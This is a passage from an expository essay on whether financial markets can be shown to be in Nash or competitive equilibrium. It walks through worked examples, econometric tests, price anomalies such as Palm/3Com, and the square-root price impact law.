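| **Seller offers 103** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.95 |

If both sellers offer 102, each expects 1.30 and would get only 1.00 or 0.90 by switching, so this is an equilibrium. If both offer 103, each expects 1.95 but could get 2.00 by undercutting, so this is only an approximate equilibrium, with ε = 0.05.

### What a record of orders leaves out

Suppose an observer sees both sellers offer 103 every day but doesn't know the numbers behind the table. The observer can't tell from these orders whether the market is in equilibrium, because several situations would produce them. The sellers may be making a small mistake. But 103 is a best response if the share is worth 100.20 to each of them, since matching the rival at 103 then earns 1.82 and undercutting earns 1.80. It is also a best response if the share is worth 100 and the sellers know that the second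 buyer comes 40% of the time. Or their firms may forbid offers below 103.

It is even harder to observe what traders would do in situations that never arise. With the original numbers, suppose each seller plans to offer 102 forever if the other ever undercuts. A seller who undercuts then gains 0.05 once and loses 0.65 on every later day. Neither seller undercuts, so the threat never appears in the record. Dou and colleagues could find such threats in their trading programs by forcing one program to deviate, but a regulator can't force a hedge fund to deviate.

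An observer who is free to assume any payoffs can explain any orders as an equilibrium, because a trader who doesn't care what happens is always playing a best response. A test therefore needs separate evidence about payoffs. In a laboratory the experimenter sets them, and court records or disclosure rules sometimes reveal what an informed trader knew. Trading profit is the obvious substitute on an exchange, but it ignores risk and the trader's other holdings.

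### Prices and the model behind them

Most tests use prices, and they usually test market efficiency instead of Nash equilibrium. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, explains that even efficiency is difficult to test, because an economist needs a model of what prices would be if they properly reflected the available information. Every test is therefore a test of both market efficiency and the pricing model, and if the test fails, either could be wrong. Economists call this the *joint-hypothesis problem*.

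For example, suppose a share pays \$5 a year forever and investors require a return of 5%, so its price is \$100. If they feel safer for a few years and require only 4%, the price rises to \$125. When they go back to requiring 5%, it falls back to \$100. An observer who assumes that the required return never changes will see a bubble and a crash. Fama reviews estimates that as much as 40% of the variation in share returns over periods of two to ten years is predictable. This predictability could come from bubbles or from changes in the return investors require. He leans towards the second explanation, partly because expected returns on shares and corporate bonds change together and in plausible ways with business conditions, but he doubts that any test can establish it.

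Economists can also draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. A study by Kenneth French and Richard Roll, which Fama cites, found that the hourly variance of share price changes is 72 times as high during trading hours as over a weekend. If noise traders caused the difference, much of the movement should later reverse. French and Roll estimated that only about 4% of the daily variance for an average share was temporary, and concluded that more information arrives during trading hours. Farmer and Geanakoplos cite the same pattern as a sign that many price changes have little to do with information.

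The joint-hypothesis problem matters less over short periods. If two models give required returns of 10% and 15% a year, they differ by only about 0.02% a day, which is trivial when a takeover bid raises a share price by 20%. Fama therefore thinks the most direct evidence on efficiency comes from *event studies*, which measure how prices react to announcements. Their results mostly support efficiency. But a few fast traders can make prices react quickly to public news whether or not everyone else is playing a best response, so a quick reaction doesn't show that the market is in equilibrium. Inefficient prices wouldn't refute Nash equilibrium either, since the block sale has equilibria in which the price falls predictably.

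### Total demand and individual incomes

An observer can use records of what a person buys to refute the claim that the person is rational. If someone buys basket A when basket B would have cost less, and later buys B when A would have cost less, no fixed preferences can explain both choices. A similar test for a whole market would be useful.

Results from the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu seemed to rule this out. They studied *excess demand*, the amount by which demand exceeds supply at each set of prices. If all traders are rational price takers with ordinary preferences, total excess demand changes continuously with prices, stays the same if every price doubles, and has a total value of zero because traders pay for purchases with sales. The *Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem* shows that, with enough traders and prices not too close to zero, any pattern of excess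 demand that meets these three conditions could come from some group of rational traders.

When the price of a good rises, its owners become richer and may respond by buying more of it. Depending on who owns what, such effects can give total demand almost any shape. Brown (1997), in *Three Lectures on the Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies*, describes an extension by Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch in which total demand can still take almost any shape even if the traders have identical preferences and own all the goods in the same proportions.

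But the theorem is about how excess demand responds to prices, which nobody observes. Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (2002), in *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory*, point out that excess demand is visible only at equilibrium prices, where it is zero. An observer can see how prices change when supplies and incomes change. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, showed that this evidence can refute competitive equilibrium if it includes each person's income.

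Suppose two people, Clara and Dan, spend all their income on rice and oil, and an observer has this record of two days.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of rice | 1 | 2 |
| Price of oil | 2 | 1 |
| Total rice | 3 | 10 |
| Total oil | 10 | 3 |
| Clara's income | 12 | 12 |
| Dan's income | 11 | 11 |

The record doesn't show who bought what, but Clara can't have bought more than 3 units of rice on day 1, because there were no more. Any basket she could have bought that day would have cost at most 10.50 at day 2's prices. So on day 2 she could have bought the same things again with money to spare, but she chose something else. By the same reasoning, she could have afforded her day 2 purchases on day 1. She would have to prefer each basket to the other, so no fixed preferences fit the record.

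If the record leaves out incomes, the same prices and supplies are consistent with equilibrium. An economist could assume that Clara wants only oil and had 20 to spend on day 1 and 3 on day 2, while Dan wants only rice and had 3 and then 20. Both markets would then clear on both days.

Brown and Matzkin's general method is to write the conditions for equilibrium as inequalities and eliminate everything the observer can't see. A familiar example of elimination is that $ax^2+bx+c=0$ (with $a\neq0$) has a real solution for $x$ exactly when $b^2-4ac\ge 0$, a condition that doesn't involve $x$. With many observations the elimination can take impractically long, but a single example like Clara's is enough to show that data could refute the theory.

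Chiappori and colleagues show that an observer who knows what each person started with can usually work out everyone's preferences from how prices respond when those holdings change. If the observer knows only the totals, and there are at least as many people as goods, they prove that essentially any smooth local relationship between total supplies and prices fits some competitive equilibrium.

This makes competitive equilibrium testable in principle, but the test would be hard to apply to shares. It assumes that preferences stay the same between observations. If Clara had learned between the two days that the oil was bad, her choices would make sense, and share traders get such news all the time. The test also assumes price taking, so it doesn't cover large traders. Donald Brown and Chris Shannon showed that, in economies where each person's share of total income is fixed, any finite set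 of data that fits competitive equilibrium also fits one to which prices would return after a small disturbance. Such data therefore can't show that an equilibrium is unstable.

### When several outcomes are equilibria

In the game with two sellers, suppose the share is worth between about 100.14 and 101.14 to each seller. Then it is an equilibrium for both to offer 102 or for both to offer 103. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which their offers sometimes differ. Only an offer of 101 would be evidence against the model, so seeing 102 or 103 does little to support it.

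De Paula (2012), in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria*, warns that ignoring the possibility of several equilibria can lead economists to use the wrong model. For example, if sellers offer 102 in one city and 103 in another, an economist who assumes a single equilibrium will conclude that the sellers or buyers differ between the cities. They may be the same in both cities but have settled on different equilibria. De Paula adds that having several equilibria doesn't always prevent an economist from estimating a model, and sometimes helps.

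Some assumptions about preferences guarantee a single competitive equilibrium. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (2024) notes that many of these results carry over to financial markets in which traders can't insure against every risk. But an observer would also have to check those assumptions. Brown and Matzkin's test avoids this problem because it checks only whether the observed prices could be equilibrium prices, even if other prices could also have cleared the market.

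### Where equilibrium models risk being wrong

The economist John Geanakoplos and the physicist Doyne Farmer argued about equilibrium for eight years, one starting as a strong supporter and the other as a sceptic, before they wrote their joint assessment. Their main complaint is that many equilibrium models are hard to prove wrong. The models often predict only whether something will rise or fall. Testing them also requires extra assumptions about preferences, and economists usually choose these assumptions for convenience.

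Expectations are similarly hard to check, because history follows only one of the many paths that traders thought possible. A forecast that turned out badly may have been reasonable. If a trader beats the market for years, a defender of efficiency can always say that the trader was taking risks nobody had measured. Farmer and Geanakoplos also follow most economists in loosely defining an equilibrium model as one in which at least some traders are rational and have consistent expectations. Economists can then explain many awkward facts by adding traders who don't meet those conditions.

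Stronger assumptions can make a theory testable. The *capital asset pricing model* restricts investors' preferences enough to predict how a share's expected return depends on its risk, measured by how the share's price moves with the whole market. Data from the 1930s to the 1960s seemed to confirm the model, but evidence against it gradually accumulated afterwards. Farmer and Geanakoplos note, however, that an equilibrium model with different assumptions might still fit the data.

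They expect equilibrium models to work when traders face a fairly simple problem, have good information and can estimate what they need to know. Their examples are option pricing, hedging and the pricing of mortgage-backed securities. The Black–Scholes formula matches option prices closely, and households repay ordinary mortgages early in roughly the way that benefits them most. They expect the models to do worse at valuing a new company, which is extremely complicated, and at explaining how people choose portfolios, which requires estimates that are very hard to make.

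The Black-Scholes formula's success in predicting option prices is weaker evidence for equilibrium than it seems, because the formula requires only that there is no arbitrage and that the share price moves in an assumed way. Option prices also moved closer to the formula's values after traders started using it to find options that were too cheap or too expensive.

No equilibrium model can describe how a market behaves away from equilibrium, including how long a profitable opportunity will last. Farmer and Geanakoplos compare this to a cold can of beer in a warm room. The physics of equilibrium gives the final temperature, but predicting how quickly the beer warms requires a different theory.

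For markets, they give the example of two trading signals used by Prediction Company, a trading firm where Farmer worked. The correlation between one signal and share price movements over the next two weeks fell from about 14% in 1975 to about 4% in 1998. Competition may have been eroding the opportunity, but the signal was still profitable after 23 years. The other signal became possible in 1983, when a change in reporting rules made new information available, and it grew stronger for more than a decade.

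Models without equilibrium can explain some market data. In one family of models, traders place and cancel orders more or less at random. These models predict how the bid-ask spread and the size of price movements depend on the rate at which orders arrive, and some of their predictions match the data. Refined versions are accurate for certain kinds of shares, whereas Lawrence Glosten's well-known equilibrium model of the same orders fits poorly. The random models produce prices that are too easy to predict, but other simulations, in which money flows towards whichever rules of thumb have been profitable, produce prices that are hard to tell apart from efficient ones. Unpredictable prices are therefore weak evidence for equilibrium.

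Farmer and Geanakoplos came to agree partly because both had designed trading strategies for hedge funds. Geanakoplos traded mortgage-backed securities using equilibrium methods, with some allowance for irrational behaviour. Farmer did nearly the opposite, trading shares on statistical patterns in past data. Both strategies were very successful. Neither could easily dismiss the other's method as useless, and they concluded that the right method depends on the problem.

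### Recovering hidden values from bids

An economist who can't test whether traders are in equilibrium can assume that they are and use the assumption to work out what they wanted, an approach called *structural estimation*. Suppose a dealer in an auction buys 30 bonds at \$99 each, and every winner pays the same price. From the other bidders' recorded bids, the economist calculates that winning one more bond would have raised the price to \$99.01 for all 31, adding \$99.31 to the dealer's total cost. A dealer who is playing a best response stops buying when the next bond is worth exactly what it adds to the total cost. The economist therefore concludes that the next bond was worth \$99.31 to the dealer, who *shaded* the bid by 31 cents.

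Hortaçsu, Kastl and Zhang (2018), in *Bid Shading and Bidder Surplus in the US Treasury Auction System*, applied a more elaborate version to US government debt auctions from July 2009 to October 2013. Primary dealers, the largest buyers, also pass on bids for some other investors, which gives them extra information. They consistently bid lower prices than other bidders. The estimates suggest that they valued the securities more highly than other bidders but bid further below their valuations.

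In total, Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that bidders paid about 0.03% less than the securities were worth to them, or \$300 for every \$1 million. Another 0.02% was lost because the securities didn't all go to the bidders who valued them most. Somaini (2014), discussing an earlier version of the paper, puts the primary dealers' share of the gain at \$6.3 billion on \$27 trillion of securities. The bidders' total gain is the most that taxpayers could save with a better auction design.

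These figures depend on what a 2015 version of the paper calls "the assumption of bidder optimization". Suppose the dealer in the example had ignored price impact and bid the \$99 that the next bond was worth. The method would still give a value of \$99.31, implying 31 cents of shading that never happened. Structural estimation can therefore measure what bidders gain if they are in equilibrium, but can't confirm that they are. Absurd values, such as one far above what the dealer would have paid for the same bond the next day, could raise doubts, but the economist still wouldn't know which assumption had failed.

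### Simulating the game

*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* starts with a simulated market. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey the method. Researchers choose a menu of trading strategies, simulate many combinations of them, and put the average profits in a payoff table like the one for the two sellers. They then look for an equilibrium of that table. For any set of strategies $s$, they can calculate

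$$\varepsilon(s)=\max_i\,\max_{s_i'}\big[u_i(s_i',s_{-i})-u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\big],$$

the most that any trader could gain by switching to another strategy on the menu. If this is zero, the strategies are an equilibrium of the table.

The table can differ from the real game because the simulator simplifies the market, average profits contain random error, and the menu leaves strategies out. If the two sellers' menu had only 101 and 103, for instance, both offering 103 would look like an equilibrium, but adding 102 would reveal the profitable deviation. Longer menus require many more simulations. With 25 identical traders, three strategies give 351 possible combinations, and ten give about 52 million. Researchers usually start with a few strategies and add others that might matter, judging by the results.

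Wah and Wellman used the method in *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions* to study whether a market maker helps other traders. Their market has one market maker and 25 ordinary traders, who each have private reasons to hold a few more or fewer shares. They found an approximate equilibrium with the market maker and another without, then compared the traders' gains. An observer of a real market could rarely make this comparison, because all the traders would have to adapt to the market maker being added or removed. In an extended version, Wah, Wright and Wellman (2017) found that market makers tend to help investors when trading is thin or investors are impatient, and help more when market makers compete with one another.

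The comparison is informative only if the strategies are close to equilibrium. Wright (2016), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, tested this with learning algorithms that could try far more strategies than the menu contained. In each test, one algorithm traded against 24 ordinary traders and a market maker, who kept to their equilibrium strategies. The markets lasted 1,000 or 4,000 time steps. The algorithms improved only until they earned about as much as the equilibrium strategies did. They could find better strategies when the others were not in equilibrium, so their failure to do so here is fairly good evidence that little was left to gain, although they couldn't try everything.

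This method can therefore give good evidence that particular strategies are close to equilibrium in a simulated market. To say the same about a real market, researchers would also need to know that real traders use similar strategies and face similar payoffs. Details of the simulator can change the result. Wright's simulator randomly assigns traders to buy or sell each time they arrive. When Wright let the learning algorithm choose instead, as traders on a real exchange do, it found a strategy that earned more than the equilibrium strategies.

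## What the gap between predicted and observed prices implies

When a price differs from the one an equilibrium model predicts, either the model describes the market wrongly or some traders aren't playing best responses. Suppose an analyst of the original block sale predicts that one fund will sell on each day, which would give a price of 94 today. Instead, both funds sell today, and the price is 88. The difference has at least five possible explanations.

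| Explanation | How it could produce a price of 88 | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payoffs | Having the cash a day early is worth more than 2 to each fund | The funds also pay for speed in other trades |
| Wrong information | Fund A knows that bad news is coming tonight, and B knows that A may know something | Bad news arrives and the price falls further |
| Missing constraint | Lenders require both funds to sell today | The loan contracts |
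| Wrong equilibrium | The funds randomise, and both happened to pick today | In many repeated sales, both sell today about 9 times in 16 |
| No equilibrium | Neither fund noticed that waiting would have earned it 2 more | The funds change their plans when somebody points this out |

The fourth explanation includes using the wrong solution concept, for example by assuming that large traders take prices as given. Only the fifth counts against equilibrium itself, and a researcher can't distinguish it from the others using the price alone.

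### Share prices and later dividends

Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, tested a simple model in which the price of shares is the best forecast of their discounted future dividends. A good forecast varies less than the thing it predicts. If a share will turn out to be worth either 90 or 110, a sensible forecast is never 80 or 120. Let $p$ be the price, $p^*$ the discounted value of the dividends that companies later paid, and $u$ the forecast error. The error can't be correlated with the price, because investors could then use the price to improve their forecast. Therefore

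$$p^*=p+u,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(p^*)=\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathrm{Var}(u)\ge \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

American data from 1871 to 1979 break this rule by a wide margin. After adjusting for inflation and long-run growth, Shiller found that the Standard and Poor's index had a standard deviation of 50.1, compared with 9.0 for the value justified by later dividends. For a version of the Dow Jones index from 1928 to 1979, the figures were 356 and 27. Even the Great Depression pushed dividends well below their long-run path for only four years. Anghel and Caraiani, in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, repeated the analysis with data from 1963 to 2018 and found that the gap had shrunk but was still large.

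The usual reply is that Shiller's model gets the payoffs wrong because it assumes that investors always require the same return. Shiller calculated that to account for the swings in prices, the required return would need a standard deviation of at least 4.36 percentage points around an average of 4.8%. It would then regularly range from about −4% to 13.5%, which he thought was far too much. He also pointed out that if the required return can vary without limit, the model fits any prices, which is the joint-hypothesis problem again.

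*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) cites work done after Shiller's by John Cochrane and Ian Martin, in which a rise from 5% to 10% in the extra return investors can expect from shares is a change of only one or two standard deviations. Expected returns therefore seem to vary by roughly the amount Shiller considered implausible. Economists still disagree about whether this variation comes from changing attitudes to risk or from mistaken optimism and pessimism.

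Asking investors what they expect should help to separate these explanations. If they knowingly accept low returns when prices are high, they should say they expect low returns. Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared several surveys in 2014 and found instead that investors expected high returns after prices had risen. This is evidence that investors make mistakes, though the people who answer surveys may not be the ones whose trades set prices, and they may not act on their answers.

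Shiller's model may also be wrong about what investors know. They may have reasonably feared disasters that never happened. Shiller replied that these disasters would have had to be many times worse than the Depression. The fear would also have had to vary over time, because a constant fear wouldn't make prices move.

A better version of this objection is that prices move because investors change their forecasts of dividend growth. If investors require 6% and expect dividends to grow by 1% a year forever, a share that will pay \$5 next year is worth \$100. If they come to expect growth of 2%, it is worth \$125. Terry Marsh and Robert Merton argued in 1986 that because managers smooth dividends, past dividends can greatly understate how much the companies' value has varied. Economists can test the growth explanation by checking whether high prices are followed by fast dividend growth or by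 low returns. American data mostly show low returns, so changing forecasts of growth probably explain only a small part of the gap.

Excess volatility can also occur when some traders play best responses, as in the noise-trader model of De Long and his co-authors. Shiller's test therefore rejects a particular pricing model but doesn't identify anyone who was trading badly.

### Two prices for the same thing

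Changes in required returns can't explain why two claims on the same money have different prices. In 1907 the Dutch company Royal Dutch and the British company Shell agreed to pool their businesses and split the income 60 to 40. Royal Dutch's shares should therefore have been worth 1.5 times as much in total as Shell's. Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora reported in 1999 that over the previous two decades, Royal Dutch's price relative to Shell's had ranged from about 35% too low to about 15% too high.

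Most explanations based on payoffs or information fail because news about oil affected both shares in the same way. Some investors paid different taxes on the two dividends, but the tax rules didn't change enough to cause such swings. Froot and Dabora found that each share tended to move with the stock market of the country where it mostly traded, as if local investors' moods were affecting it.

Selling either share short was fairly easy, but arbitrageurs had no date by which the prices had to come together. In 1997, when Royal Dutch was 8–10% too expensive, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management bet that the gap would close. After Russia defaulted in 1998, the fund needed cash and had to close its positions when the gap was about 22%. It lost money even though it was right about the relative value of the shares. The wider gap would have cost it roughly \$12 for every \$100 of Royal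 Dutch it had sold short.

For Palm and 3Com, there was a date when the price gap should close, but short selling was difficult. In March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm, its handheld computer subsidiary, to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at \$95.06, so the Palm shares that came with one 3Com share were worth about \$145. But 3Com closed at \$81.81. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable company with plenty of cash, was worth minus \$63 a share.

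An arbitrageur would have wanted to buy 3Com, sell Palm short and wait. In a 2003 study, Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler explain why this was hard. Few Palm shares were available to borrow, and lenders charged high fees for them. Arbitrageurs could also bet against Palm with options, but two weeks after the sale this brought in only about \$39 a share, when Palm itself traded at about \$55. That discount used up roughly all of the apparent profit.

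The difficulty of short selling explains why the gap lasted, but not why anybody paid \$95 for Palm. Someone who wanted 1,525 Palm shares could have bought 1,000 shares of 3Com for about \$82,000 instead of paying \$145,000 for Palm directly. They would have received the Palm shares a few months later and kept their stake in the rest of 3Com. Even if 3Com had cancelled the distribution, it would still have owned nearly all of Palm.

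Some buyers may have had a good reason to buy Palm, such as a plan to resell within days or to lend their shares for a high fee. Account records could show how many did. Anyone who bought Palm, did not lend it out and held it until the distribution could have done better by buying 3Com instead, whatever other traders did. Of the four gaps, this one is the clearest evidence that some traders were not playing best responses.

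### When money moves into shares

If investors sell \$1 of bonds to buy \$1 of shares, dividends don't change, so the simplest models predict that the total value of shares won't change either. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that it rises by about \$5, with estimates from \$3 to \$8. Most models that allow for any effect predict one about a hundred times smaller.

A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. One fund owns all the shares, worth \$80, and \$20 of bonds. Its rules require it to keep 80% of its money in shares. An outside investor buys \$1 of shares with \$1 of bonds. The fund now has \$21 of bonds, so its remaining shares have to be worth \$84. Together with the investor's \$1, the market is now worth \$85. The price has to rise by that much because the fund has no other reason to sell.

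Real funds aren't this rigid. In the full model, the rise in total value for each dollar is

$$M=\frac{1}{1-\theta+\kappa(\delta+\varphi)},$$

where $\theta$ is the proportion that funds hold in shares, $\kappa$ is how strongly they respond to a change in expected returns, $\delta$ is the dividend yield and $\varphi$ is the speed at which flows of money reverse. With $\theta=87.5\%$, $\kappa=1$, $\delta=3.7\%$ and $\varphi=4\%$, $M$ is about 5. A textbook investor with no constraints would have a $\kappa$ of about 22, which would reduce $M$ to about 0.55.

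To measure the effect, Gabaix and Koijen needed purchases unrelated to news. They took American data from 1993 to 2018 on large groups of investors and removed the part of each group's trading that moved with everyone else's. If pension funds, for example, bought for their own reasons, the price rise showed how much it took to make others sell. The estimate was 7.1 when they removed one hidden common influence and 5.3 when they removed two. If they missed another influence that affects large investors more than small ones, the estimate is wrong. Other economists have since refined the method. Qian (2023) and Hahn, He and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Instrumental Variables*, both find that investors differ in how they respond, and Hahn and colleagues see "nuanced support" for the hypothesis.

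van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, object that such estimates say little about how strongly investors respond to prices. Suppose a central bank credibly promises to keep a share's price 1% higher for a year. Once the price has jumped, investors have no reason to sell, because the return over the coming months is the same as before. An economist who saw this would conclude that investors ignore prices. But when the programme ended, the same investors would sell heavily to avoid the fall. If investors can trade every day and a price change lasts two years on average, the standard method finds only 1/730 of their true response.

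The critics accept that flows move prices. They show that a permanent purchase could plausibly have a multiplier of 2 or more even if nothing restricts investors. On this view, the effect in older models is tiny partly because the models were wrongly solved as if a lasting change in demand were brief. *Demand Elasticity in Dynamic Asset Pricing* finds a smaller bias of the same general kind, in a model where the standard method measures about 40% of investors' true response to expected returns. Fuchs, Fukuda and Neuhann (2026) go further and argue that these measurements reflect an economist's assumptions and can't be used to confirm them.

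Chaudhry (2026), discussing van Binsbergen and colleagues' paper, summarises estimates that buying 1% of a company's shares raises their price by about 2%. One would expect buying 1% of the whole market to raise prices by more, because an investor who finds Ford too expensive can buy General Motors, but nothing is a close substitute for all shares at once.

The constraints are easier to check than the multiplier. Gabaix and Koijen confirm that many funds have strict rules about how much they hold in shares. Hedge funds could take the other side, but they own less than 5% of the market and tend to sell in bad times. The best test of how investors respond would be an unexpected price change that everyone knew would reverse by the next trading period. Unconstrained investors would trade heavily against it and constrained ones would hardly react, but such events are rare.

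Information could also explain part of the effect of purchases on prices, as in Kyle's insider model. If so, good news should follow the purchases, but Gabaix and Koijen find that flows into shares are only weakly related to economic growth. Flows can also move prices without anyone making a large mistake, because the reward for betting against them is small.

### The square-root law

The best-measured gap concerns large orders that a trader splits into many small ones. In Kyle's model, impact is linear, so an order four times as large moves the price four times as far. In real markets it moves the price only about twice as far. The usual formula is

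$$I=Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}},$$

where $I$ is the average price change, $Q$ the size of the order, $V$ the day's trading volume, $\sigma$ the day's volatility and $Y$ a number close to 1. Suppose $Y=1$ and a share typically moves 2% a day. Buying 1% of the day's volume raises its price by about 0.2%, and buying 4% raises it by about 0.4%.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law with records of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the power of $Q$ for each share, counting a share twice if it traded both before and after a change in the exchange's system. The 2,299 estimates had an average of 0.489 and a standard deviation of 0.071. If the true power were 1/2 for every share, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.062. They got nearly the same average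 for 1,293 individual traders.

This makes it difficult to attribute the gap to the payoffs in Kyle's model. If the asset's value doesn't follow a normal distribution, the price rule curves, but the shape of the curve depends on the distribution. It would be a strange coincidence if every share in Tokyo had the distribution that gives a square root. Uncertainty about whether an insider is present doesn't obviously explain it either, since in the simple case it makes the price rule steeper for large orders, while a square root gets flatter.

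Changing only the shape of the price rule would also let traders profit from manipulation. Suppose impact were permanent and grew with the square root of order size. A trader could buy 100 lots one at a time, each raising the price by 1, and pay about 50 above the starting price on average. Selling all 100 in one order would lower the price by only 10, so the trader would receive at least 90 above the starting price. *Price Impact* (2009) cites proofs that if impact is permanent, only a linear rule prevents this kind of manipulation. Under a square-root rule, then, the impact of an order has to fade. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) found in the Tokyo data that the effect of each small order also follows a square root in its size and then decays with time.

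Economists and physicists have tried to derive the law from what market makers would rationally do. Two prominent models predict that the power of $Q$ depends on the distribution of large order sizes, and this distribution differs from share to share. Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship and rejected both models. Maitrier and colleagues describe a third model, by Saddier and Marsili, in which market makers like Glosten and Milgrom's don't know how much of the trading is informed. This model gives a square root under certain conditions.

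A newer argument starts from the assumption that arbitrageurs remove every predictable price movement, so that prices would be unpredictable with or without a particular trader. The trader's own impact must then be unpredictable from one moment to the next. Each order adds the same amount to the variance of the price, so $n$ orders add $n$ times as much, and the typical impact grows with the square root of $n$.

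Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, reply that this explains the typical size of the impact but not its average. If a price moves up or down by 1 on each of 100 coin tosses, it typically ends about 10 from where it started, but its average change is zero. An average impact of that size would require the market to recognise which anonymous orders belong together and roughly when the sequence began, which they consider implausible.

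*Diffusive Market Impact* (Bonart, 2026), published a few days later, describes how arbitrageurs could remove the predictable part of a trader's impact without recognising the trader. Each arbitrageur sees past returns and a private signal about one part of how the price would have moved without the trader, and removes the movements they can predict. If the signals together cover every part, only unpredictable impact remains. This is a demanding assumption about the market as a whole, and nobody can check it directly.

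Bouchaud and colleagues favour a mechanical explanation instead. In one such theory, the volume that traders are willing to trade at a given price is proportional to its distance from the current price. Moving the price by $x$ then uses up volume proportional to $x^2$, so an order of size $Q$ moves the price in proportion to $\sqrt Q$. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) connects this theory with Gabaix and Koijen's multiplier. But the theory doesn't fully fit the data either, since the square-root relationship appears for orders about 300 times smaller than the standard version predicts.

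Maitrier and colleagues' strongest evidence for a mechanical cause is that artificial large orders, which they assembled from small orders sent by different traders, followed the same law. This counts against theories in which the market recognises an informed trader's sequence of orders. It is weaker evidence against information-based explanations in general, because market makers who can't tell orders apart would treat them all as possibly informed, as they do in Kyle's model. A linear law wouldn't have proved that information was the cause either. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) points out that the price in Kyle's model moves towards what the insider believes, whether or not the insider is right.

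Two further tests could separate the explanations. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, one reading of the arbitrage argument implies that an isolated order, placed long after the trader's previous one, shouldn't follow the law. Data from their own firm seem to contradict this, but they say they need to look again. Bonart proposes a second test, which nobody has yet run, of a trader whose orders follow a very different pattern from the rest of the market's. If the arbitrage argument is right, that trader's orders should affect prices according to a different rule.

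The evidence on the square-root law shows that Kyle's formula is wrong for large orders, and it limits which equilibrium models could replace it. But it gives no particular reason to think that there is no equilibrium, because none of it identifies a trader who could have done better.

### Why a wrong price may not be profitable

Even professionals may be unable to profit from a wrong price, as Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Arbitrageurs mostly invest other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. When a mispricing gets worse, the arbitrageur's opportunity improves, but the clients see a loss and may withdraw their money.

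Suppose a fund puts all of its \$50 million into a share that costs \$80 and is worth \$100. The price then falls to \$60, which leaves the fund with \$37.5 million. If the clients withdraw a dollar for each dollar lost, the fund has to sell a third of its shares at \$60. When the price reaches \$100, the clients have made 8% in total instead of 25%. If they had withdrawn everything at \$60, they would have lost 25%, even though the fund had valued the share correctly.

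A fund that expects clients to withdraw money after losses will keep some in reserve and bet less at the start, which leaves the price further from fundamental value. Arbitrage is weakest when prices are most wrong, because that is when arbitrageurs have lost the most money. Long-Term Capital Management's experience with Royal Dutch and Shell was similar, except that the pressure came from its lenders rather than its clients.

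Small mistakes can be just as hard to exploit. *Zoom Technologies, Inc. vs. the Efficient Markets Hypothesis* (Zack_M_Davis, 2020) describes how demand for Zoom's video calls during the pandemic raised the share price of Zoom Technologies, an unrelated company that may not have existed since 2015. Anyone could look this up, but a short seller would have had to find shares to borrow and withstand losses as the price rose, most steeply over about a week in March. Regulators then suspended trading. Existing shareholders could have made money by selling, but there were few of them.

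The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes between *efficient* prices, whose average change you can't predict, and *inexploitable* prices, whose changes you may be able to predict but can't profit from. Suppose 20,000 optimists want to buy 10,000 houses, and everyone else can see that prices will fall. The sceptics can refuse to buy, but they can't sell short a house they don't own, so the optimists set the price. But any of the sceptics would want to buy a house that was obviously too cheap. Such a market can therefore have many overpriced houses and few underpriced ones.

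### Why an unbeatable price may be wrong

The opposite inference, that prices must be right if nobody can beat the market, is invalid. In the housing example, the sceptics can't profit even though houses are too expensive. The inference can fail even when trading is easy and cheap.

*This piece is proving to have legs* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raised the worry that if flows push prices away from fundamental value, as Gabaix and Koijen hypothesize, investors should be able to earn excess returns by betting against those flows. Gabaix and Koijen's model implies that the profit could be tiny. Suppose shares worth \$100 pay \$3 a year, and a permanent flow of money raises their price to \$110. The dividend yield falls from 3% to about 2.7%, so as long as the price stays 10% too high, a buyer earns only about 0.3 percentage points a year less than at the correct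 price.

A difference of 0.3 points in expected annual return is too small to detect in practice. Annual returns in Shiller's data have a standard deviation of 17.6%, so establishing the difference at two standard errors would take nearly 14,000 years. Even if shares cost twice their fundamental value, the expected return would be only about 2 points lower, which is less than one standard error with 30 years of data. The failure of fund managers to beat the market is therefore good evidence that prices are hard to exploit, but very weak evidence that the market as a whole is correctly valued.

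One can defend the claim that prices are right by redefining "right". In comments about investors buying the wrong Zoom stock, one reader argued that people's habit of misreading share names is part of the information that a price reflects. Another asked whether the efficient-market hypothesis then meant anything. If "right" means only that nobody can do better by trading, the claim no longer implies anything about what the company will pay its owners.

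That weaker meaning is closer to Nash equilibrium but still differs from it. It usually concerns whether clever outsiders can make a profit, while Nash equilibrium also requires that the people who pay too much have no better option. The optimistic house buyers would have been better off renting for a year, so they are not playing best responses, even though no hedge fund can take advantage of them. To tell whether a market is in equilibrium, an observer therefore has to examine what its ordinary buyers and sellers could have done instead.
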